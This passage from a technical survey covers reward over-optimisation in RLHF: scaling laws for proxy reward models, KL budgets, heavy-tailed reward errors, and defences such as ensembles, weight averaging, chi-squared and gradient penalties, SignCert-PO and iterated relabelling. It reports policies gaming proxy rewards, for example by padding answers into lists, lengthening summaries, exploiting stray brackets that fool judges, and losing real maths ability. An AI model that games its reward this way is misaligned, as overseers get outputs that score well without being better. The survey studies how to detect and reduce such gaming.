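The set-up remains a standard way to test remedies for over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare its own training method with several earlier ones on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm's instructions.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the newest large experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much stronger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained Qwen proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these pairs and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, which takes best-of-n to about 8 nats. Their main result is a law relating the highest achievable gold score to the amount of training data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not establish.

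Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the straight early part of the curve. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 · KL), which is about 1.4 standard deviations for each unit of d. An a of 1 would be about 70% of the maximum. The gold scores in their data were somewhat lopsided, with a longer tail of bad responses, so the limit is only approximate.

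Aouad and colleagues also relaxed one of Gao and colleagues' simplifications. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the margin. Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them, and the relation between data and peak score still held. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of the starting policy's responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning. Because they did not train any policies, their results do not test the formula for actual training.

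Choi and colleagues derived a curve of the same shape as the best-of-n formula and tested it on human ratings instead of a gold model. For small amounts of optimisation, they prove that the human-rated gain is approximately

A · √KL + B · KL

This applies to the ideal reweighting of responses under a KL penalty, described earlier. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. B is usually negative when the proxy becomes less informative among its highest-scoring responses. If human and proxy scores were jointly normal, B would be zero and the gain would follow a straight line.

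On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, the two-term formula predicted gains on new items better than the first term alone. But the tests covered divergences only up to 0.1 nats, less than the 0.19 nats used by best-of-2. The researchers stress that a negative B means gains are slowing and does not predict an eventual decline. The human data therefore support the early part of the curve but do not test the peak or the fall. A policy trained with DPO achieved only about half the gain that the ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence.

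The creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues showed the same decline with AI judges, and a comparison of two runs shows why researchers should plot the whole curve. In the run described earlier, which used a thinking judge trained to imitate the gold model, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 by the last step. In a second run, which used the same thinking judge without that training, the policy ended at 542. Anyone who compared only the final ratings would conclude that training the judge did harm, although the policy with the trained judge reached the higher peak.

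KL divergence has proved a less dependable measure of over-optimisation than the smooth curves of 2022 might suggest. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for varied outputs. Divergence grew steadily in Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence, but only with one model family and one training method. A developer who changes the model or the method therefore needs to measure a new curve rather than reuse a safe divergence from an earlier project.

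## Deciding how hard to optimise

A developer has to choose a limit on optimisation before a run starts. In best-of-n sampling, the limit is n. In reinforcement learning, it can be a number of steps, a fixed penalty β, or a target KL divergence that the training code maintains by adjusting β during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Each of these limits amounts to a *KL budget*, which is the distance K, in nats, that the policy may move from its starting point. If the budget is too small, the policy misses gains that a good proxy could still provide, while too large a budget lets it continue past the peak in true reward.

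Two methods from 2026 estimate what a budget can achieve before anyone trains a policy. One uses the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and the other uses a few hundred outputs that several people have rated.

### The budget a dataset can support

More comparisons make a better proxy, so a policy should be able to move further before the proxy misleads it. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much further. With M comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

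√(the smaller of log M and K)

With M comparisons and an optimisation budget of K nats, extra comparisons bring no benefit if K is smaller than log M, and extra optimisation brings none if K is larger. The budget should therefore grow in step with log M, which is slow, since doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats.

The result comes from a deliberately simple model. It has a fixed list of possible responses, each with a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, regardless of its quality. The dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the qualities. The starting policy picks among suitable responses without regard to quality, so the average quality of its responses is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way,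 and its gain Δ is the average quality of its responses minus μ.

Two short arguments limit that gain. The first concerns the KL budget and uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the chosen response,

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the starting policy)

Let f be t × (quality − μ), for some positive number t. The left side is then tΔ. Quality under the starting policy is normal, so the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

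Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the limit mentioned earlier.

The second argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The dataset contains no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than find the best suitable response among those in the comparisons, and on average at most 2pM of them are suitable. Let Z be the amount by which the best one's quality exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (quality − μ)) over the suitable responses, and that sum averages at most 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms,

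average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t as before gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The two limits look alike because both describe the best of many normal draws, which averages about σ√(2 log N) for N draws. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to select the best of e^K responses, while the dataset provides about 2pM to choose from. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.3σ. A budget of 5.3 nats allows at most the same gain, so a larger budget would not raise the limit.

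A well-designed dataset can come close to these limits. Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response that its budget allows. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the data are the constraint. Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the ceiling by a factor of roughly √2 at most. When labels are noisy, the policy uses each response's share of wins instead of its rank, and the gain grows at the same rate.

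Nobody knows p, which represents how far comparisons collected for some prompts carry over to others, for a real language model. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch. Suppose best-of-n peaked at n = 400 with a proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons, and the developer now has 80,000. Four times the data supports log 4, or about 1.4, more nats of divergence by the upper limit, and half as much by the gain that the constructed dataset achieves. The divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the developer could reasonably test values of n between 800 and 1,600.

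The model explains why gains level off but not why quality falls. In the model, a response's proxy score is its expected quality given the comparisons, so the average score always equals the policy's average quality, and optimising the proxy hard does not lower quality. With a fitted reward model, the two averages can differ, so optimising too hard can lower quality.

### What the experiment tested

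Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with the gold-model experiment described earlier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena users, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs per prompt. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 (300,000).

For each setting, they trained proxies on ten dataset sizes and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. They then compared how well four functions of M fit the ten peaks. The table gives the share of variation each function explained (R²) in four of the ten settings. "Reweighting" is the approximation to ideal reinforcement learning mentioned earlier.

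| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly does not grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, or to its square root. It is much harder to tell whether the gain grows with √log M, as predicted, or with log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √log M is almost a linear function of log M. On the smallest proxy, √log M fits barely better than log M with exact labels and slightly worse with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

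Returns diminish sharply under either form. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%, though the measured gain may rise by a different percentage because the fitted lines have an intercept. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise √log M by only 22% and would cost $15 million to $105 million at recent prices for human labels.

These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to raise K with log M still rests on the model. Aouad and colleagues also did not use human labels or a trained policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n, so a KL budget worked out for best-of-n could stop a training run much too early. The model also does not cover labelling the policy's newer outputs during training, which helped in experiments by Ziegler and colleagues and by Ye and Benton.

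### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Two proxies trained on equally many comparisons can differ greatly in quality, so a developer also needs evidence about the particular proxy. Choi and colleagues get it from people's ratings of the kind of output the developer wants to improve. In their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), at least two people rate each of a few hundred outputs, and the proxy scores the same outputs. Two numbers, A and B, then forecast the gain in human ratings through the two-term formula given earlier:

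gain ≈ A · √K + B · K

Choi and colleagues write d for K, the KL divergence itself, whereas Gao and colleagues' d is its square root.

Let Z be an output's proxy score, after subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Let J be its human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 × average of J·Z

B = average of J·Z² − ⅔ × (average of J·Z) × (average of Z³)

To derive these, multiply each output's weight by e^(sZ), where s is small. This is the ideal reweighting under a KL penalty. The average human rating rises by about

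s × average of J·Z + (s²/2) × average of J·Z²

and the KL divergence is about

s²/2 + (s³/3) × average of Z³

Solving the second expression for s and substituting it into the first gives A and B.

The first part of B is negative when outputs with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to have below-average ratings. The second part corrects for skewed proxy scores. When a few outputs score far above the rest, a given increase in s adds more KL divergence, so a fixed KL limit allows a smaller increase in s.

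One test used 1,600 summaries that three experts had each rated for coherence on a five-point scale. One expert's ratings served as the proxy, and the average of the other two as the gold standard. Averaged over the three choices of expert, A was 1.090 and B was −0.094. At K = 0.1, the forecast is

1.090 × √0.1 − 0.094 × 0.1 = 0.3447 − 0.0094 ≈ 0.335

The actual gain from reweighting averaged 0.332. For factual consistency, which the same experts also rated, A was higher, at 1.221, but B was −0.812, which lowers the forecast to 0.305. The actual gain was 0.282. Judging by A alone, consistency should have improved more than coherence. Consistency ratings already averaged 4.66 out of 5, so reweighting probably had little room to improve them.

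Those coefficients came from the full set of summaries. For the main tests, the researchers calculated A and B on 30% of the outputs, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average error at K = 0.1. Each row has its own rating scale, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Outputs and proxy | Actual gain | Error using A and B | Error using A alone |
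|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The forecasts were off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. Including B helped on average, though hardly at all for stories. Reweighting the rated outputs directly and reading off the gain worked just as well as using the formula. Calibration and test outputs could share prompts, so the results do not show how well a forecast carries over to new prompts.

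Reliability, which the intraclass correlation measures, cannot replace A, because raters can agree closely with one another about outputs that the proxy scores inaccurately. A forecast based on reliability alone was off by 0.088 in the first row, five times PACE's error. When the researchers shuffled the proxy's scores at random among the outputs, the actual gain vanished but the reliability forecast stayed high.

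B is hard to estimate. Its 95% interval included zero in a quarter to a half of the splits. Using two expert ratings per summary as the gold standard, instead of one, reduced the average forecast error from 0.027 to 0.014. A second rating for each of 300 outputs requires 300 extra judgements, which the developer can reuse to compare other proxies on the same outputs.

Choi and colleagues pooled outputs from many prompts in these tests. A developer who plans to train a policy should instead calculate A and B from several responses to each prompt and average over prompts, as with Ye and Benton's correlation. Choi and colleagues did this in their one test of a trained policy.

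That test used DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 968 pairs labelled by one public reward model and a second reward model as the gold standard. At an average divergence of 0.04 nats, ideal reweighting would have gained 0.042 and the forecast gain was 0.038, but the trained policy gained 0.021, about half the forecast. A cautious developer might therefore halve a PACE forecast before deciding whether a run is worthwhile, though one small experiment without human ratings is weak evidence for any particular discount.

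The method covers only gentle optimisation, up to a limit of 0.1 nats, which is enough to turn a 50:50 choice between two responses into 72:28. Solving the formula for its peak would therefore be a mistake. For the coherence ratings, it would put the peak at 34 nats, and the ratings don't support a forecast that far beyond the limit. PACE is more useful for rejecting proxies. If A is near zero or negative, there is little reason to train against the proxy. If A is clearly positive, the best-of-n test described earlier can show whether the gains continue.

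### When a small budget gives no protection

The earlier example of a one-in-a-billion response showed how a policy can exploit an extreme score with only a small increase in KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that no KL limit prevents this when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed enough to give its scores a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. If the scores have such a tail, then for any target score and any KL limit, some policy within the limit has an average proxy score above the target, even though its outputs may be no better than the starting policy's.

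The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the tiny probability that a response from the starting policy scores above it. Raise that probability to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all the other responses to make room. The average score rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now scores at least t. The KL cost is approximately

(c/t) × log[(c/t)/q]

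As t grows, the fraction c/t shrinks and log(1/q) grows. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero. The table shows the KL divergence with c = 10 for a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, and a light tail, q = e^(−t). In every entry, the average score rises by at least ten points.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
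|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 are what the starting policy would have written. Someone who monitored the KL divergence and read a few hundred samples would probably notice nothing wrong, even though the average score had risen by ten points or more. The inequality behind the σ√(2K) limit gives no bound here, because the average of e^f is infinite when f is heavy-tailed. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on quality would still hold, but the policy could raise its score without gaining any quality.

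The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A policy can't receive the reward for the one-in-a-billion response if it never writes that response. Best-of-n is also much less exposed to this problem, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before.

Current reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normal, though it was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random token strings were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found only inputs so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But we can learn little about one-in-a-billion events from 16,000 sampled responses,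 and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of each proxy score to a power of up to ten and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses does not change. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on such scores under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. Raising scores to a power also squeezes small ones together (0.5 becomes 0.004), which could itself harm training, but adding occasional large random errors produced the same pattern. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in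 a response's probability more heavily, gave steadier results.

Light-tailed errors do not make a KL budget safe either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without bound. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell, and the paper suggests that real errors depend on quality. In a variation on one of its examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy errs only on responses within one standard deviation of the average, with normal errors of standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error on an ordinary response than from outstanding quality, so extreme optimisation selects ordinary responses.

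Heavy-tailed error is most plausible when a score has no upper limit and a rare fault can inflate it enormously. It can occur with an unbounded reward model or a reward measured in money, but not with an AI judge that grades from 1 to 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also argues, without a proof, that a fixed KL target is riskier than a fixed penalty. Under a fixed target, once rare extreme responses supply most of the average score, making them more extreme raises that average more than keeping ordinary answers good.

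Capping the score removes the heavy tail. By the same argument that gives the σ√(2K) limit, a score confined to a range of width w can rise by at most w√(K/2), which is 0.35 points on a ten-point scale at 0.0024 nats. Capping is harmless if the extreme scores are errors, but some real outcomes, such as financial returns, are also heavy-tailed. An agent that trades shares for a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both are past the cap.

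## Reducing over-optimisation during training

A KL budget limits how far a policy can exploit a proxy's errors, but it does not correct them. Other defences aim to let the policy improve for longer before quality falls. Some change the score or how the policy learns from it, while others retrain the proxy as the policy changes.

### Scoring with several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons differ slightly from one training run to the next. Their scores are mostly similar for outputs that resemble the training data but can differ for outputs that don't. A group of such models is called an *ensemble*, and disagreement among their scores is a sign that a score may be wrong.

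Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. In this invented example, the models score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score response B at 2.5.

| Combined score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | 2.5 |

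The mean puts A ahead because of a single high score, which may well be a mistake. The other two rules put B ahead.

Coste and colleagues tested these ensemble rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Using the mean score led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, while using the lowest score or the variance-penalised score did not lead to it with either clean or noisy labels.

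In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the final gold score was lower.

The drawback of an ensemble is that developers must fine-tune several reward models and run all of them on every response. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

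Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points below the others', the lowest score always comes from that model, and the other four have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

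### Errors that every member shares

Tests with random label flips favour ensembles, because the flips contain no pattern for all five models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings, which do contain such patterns. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

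The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons but diverged on optimised outputs, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two from different runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

An ensemble of reward models works better if its members are pretrained separately. When Reddit summaries were chosen by best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter proxy, a larger reward model scored them above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times, although the researchers released their pretrained models.

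In reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent the policy from exploiting the score. The researchers found five habits that the ensemble encouraged just as its members did:

- Answers to requests for help took the form of a list about 50% of the time, compared with 8% in the training comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
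- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The last two make sense as ways to avoid mistakes, since a summary that makes few claims is unlikely to be wrong. All the ensemble members had learned the same associations from the same data, so their scores agreed and a variance penalty had no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about close calls but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where every member extrapolates in the same direction.

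A simple formula shows the limit. If each member's error has a shared part with variance V_s and an independent part with variance V_i, the average of k members has error variance

V_s + V_i/k

If the error that all ensemble members share and the error independent to each member both have a variance of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it similarly converges to the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

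### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights, rather than their scores, into one model. Training the reward models takes as much compute as training an ensemble, but scoring a response takes no more than with a single proxy. The reward models need to come from the same pretrained model, so weight averaging loses the extra diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The averaged model also produces only one score per response, so there is no disagreement between members to penalise.

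Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a new reward model in each of four rounds and compared averaging the models' weights with averaging their scores. The two methods gave similar results, and neither clearly beat using the newest model alone. However, these reward models had learned from different policies' outputs, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble share a dataset. They also had only 70 million parameters each, and ensembles of 160-million-parameter models did much better.

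### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

A KL penalty charges little for making a very rare response much more common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π₀, of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1]²

Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, compared with the KL divergence of only 0.15 nats given earlier. The difference arises because chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, while KL takes its logarithm.

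Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it correlates with quality on ordinary behaviour. They prove that this correlation guarantees some improvement if the policy does not move too far in chi-squared divergence. A short argument gives a guarantee of this kind. Put the proxy's score and true quality on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. Then

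proxy score = r × quality + error

where the error is uncorrelated with quality and has variance 1 − r². Training changes the average error by the average, under π₀, of (π/π₀ − 1) × error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change to √((1 − r²) · χ²), so

quality gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

Suppose the starting policy has two equally likely responses to each prompt, and the proxy scores the better one higher on 90% of prompts. The correlation between proxy score and true quality is then 0.8. If training shifts every prompt to 90:10 in favour of the response the proxy scores higher, the proxy gain is 0.8 and χ² is 0.64. The guaranteed quality gain is (0.8 − 0.48)/0.8, or 0.4 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.64.

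The guarantee runs out quickly. For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which gives the following requirements.

| n | χ² | Proxy gain | Correlation needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | 0.91 |

Quality may well rise even when the correlation is weaker than the bound requires, since the bound assumes the worst possible pattern of proxy errors. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to optimise very little.

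Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the trained and starting policies visit each combination of situation and action. They do this because, when an agent acts over many steps, a small change in its choices can lead to situations that the starting policy never met. They estimate the difference with an additional network trained to tell the policies apart. For a language model that writes one response to a prompt, comparing the probabilities of whole responses already serves this purpose.

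Experiments compared chi-squared and KL penalties in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to penalty strength than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. Neither penalty corrects errors in the proxy reward for responses that the starting policy already produces often.

### Penalising steep gradients

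Ackermann and colleagues argue that many exploits are narrow peaks in the proxy's score. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score because it contains a few stray brackets, but score nearly the same answer lower without them. If two similar responses differ little in true quality, a large gap between their scores must be an error.

They turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's loss. Suppose 10% of the pairs that a policy writes are similar enough for their true rewards to differ by at most 0.2, but the proxy scores them more than 3 points apart. The proxy's average loss must then exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

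2 × [σ(3) − σ(0.2)]² × 0.10 ≈ 0.03

The proof assumes a policy that chooses from a continuous range of actions, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two pieces of text. The argument therefore motivates the method for language models but does not guarantee that it will work.

To steer the policy away from such peaks, the researchers subtract a multiple of the squared gradient of the average reward. A large gradient means a small change in the policy's weights would change the reward a lot. They estimate the effect of this penalty by moving the weights slightly along the gradient and recalculating it. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% longer.

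The first two rows below show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answers over reference answers on AlpacaFarm's instructions. That model had also labelled the proxy's training pairs, so it served as the gold standard. The last two rows show true accuracy on grade-school maths after training against a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
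|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% on the maths problems, so training without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve them.

In experiments with a separate gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues used a related technique, the *reference reset*, which replaces the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. With resets, the gold model scored a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's Reddit summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2% without them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy did not benefit (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without).

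In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. Each round of ideal training multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so i rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/i. In the experiments, however, no fixed penalty matched the results with resets, and long training between resets led the policy to flatter regions, where the proxy was more accurate.

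A gradient penalty does not help when the proxy's errors are broad and gradual rather than steep. If a proxy's score rises gently with every added sentence, for example, the penalty will not stop a policy from lengthening its answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even steer the policy towards a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

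The sign of a response's advantage decides whether training makes the response likelier or rarer. Ono and colleagues ask how much the proxy would have to change for that sign to flip. The advantage equals the weights of the proxy's last layer applied to the difference between the response's hidden state and the group's average. The smallest change to the weights that flips the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the hidden state from the group's average

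SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. The multiplier is therefore lower for responses that the proxy represents as unusual, unless their scores are also far from average.

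The table shows how often a gold standard preferred each policy's output to a reference response. The gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The ensemble has three small members so that its total size is comparable to the single proxy's.

| Task and policy | Before training | Usual training | Ensemble with variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
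|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat the usual training in five of the six settings and took no longer per step. The ensemble did worse than one larger proxy on every summarisation test, so a developer with a fixed amount of memory may do better with a single large reward model. In the summarisation tests with the smallest policy, the ensemble did not improve even with larger members.

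These gains are probably overstated. Ono and colleagues used the gold standard's win rates to choose the settings for every method, which a developer could not do without collecting judgements of many trial runs. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, and a method that triples a weak baseline's win rate may add little to a strong one. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia policy of the same size on the same task, with the same gold model and much the same algorithm. With an ordinary, well-tuned KL penalty, they reached 62.2%, slightly better than SignCert-PO's 60.0%, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

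SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very small. It helped most when the proxy was trained on relatively few comparisons. It cannot detect errors that persist when the proxy's weights change slightly, such as a firmly learned preference for long answers.

### Collecting fresh labels in rounds

Collecting new judgements of the policy's current outputs addresses the problem more directly. Bai and colleagues retrained weekly for this purpose, because the newest policies produced the high-scoring responses that the earlier data lacked. In each round they trained the policy from the original starting point instead of continuing from the previous round's policy. Ye and Benton's update loop applies the same idea with an AI expert.

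Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve, R = d(a − b · log d) with d = √KL, to predict how much repeated rounds should help. Assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each contributes

(d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k))

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives

R = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

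Splitting the distance d into k rounds therefore adds b · d · log k to the gold score. With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 3.0, four rounds 4.3 and eight rounds 5.5. Each doubling adds about 1.2 but takes twice as many extra rounds of labelling as the one before.

The formula cannot hold for every k, because it predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round. Assuming that a and b stay constant is also optimistic. Under that assumption, if the policy may move further with each round, the peak shifts to k times the original distance and becomes k times as high, so the tenth round would help as much as the first.

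Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and a new policy. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

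The best results came from training each new proxy on the labels from all the rounds so far. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth proxy learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. But using recent labels also helps. When each proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons, the final policy still avoided the first round's collapse, in which the gold score fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats.

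The starting policy also mattered. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that had over-optimised in one round usually carried the damage into the next, and its outputs had also become too similar for it to explore alternatives.

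Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, but the arrangement closest to this did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. This does not quite refute the formula, which assumes that a fixed distance is divided into shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round and often went past the peak gold score. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy should therefore stop each round early, while the gold score is still rising.

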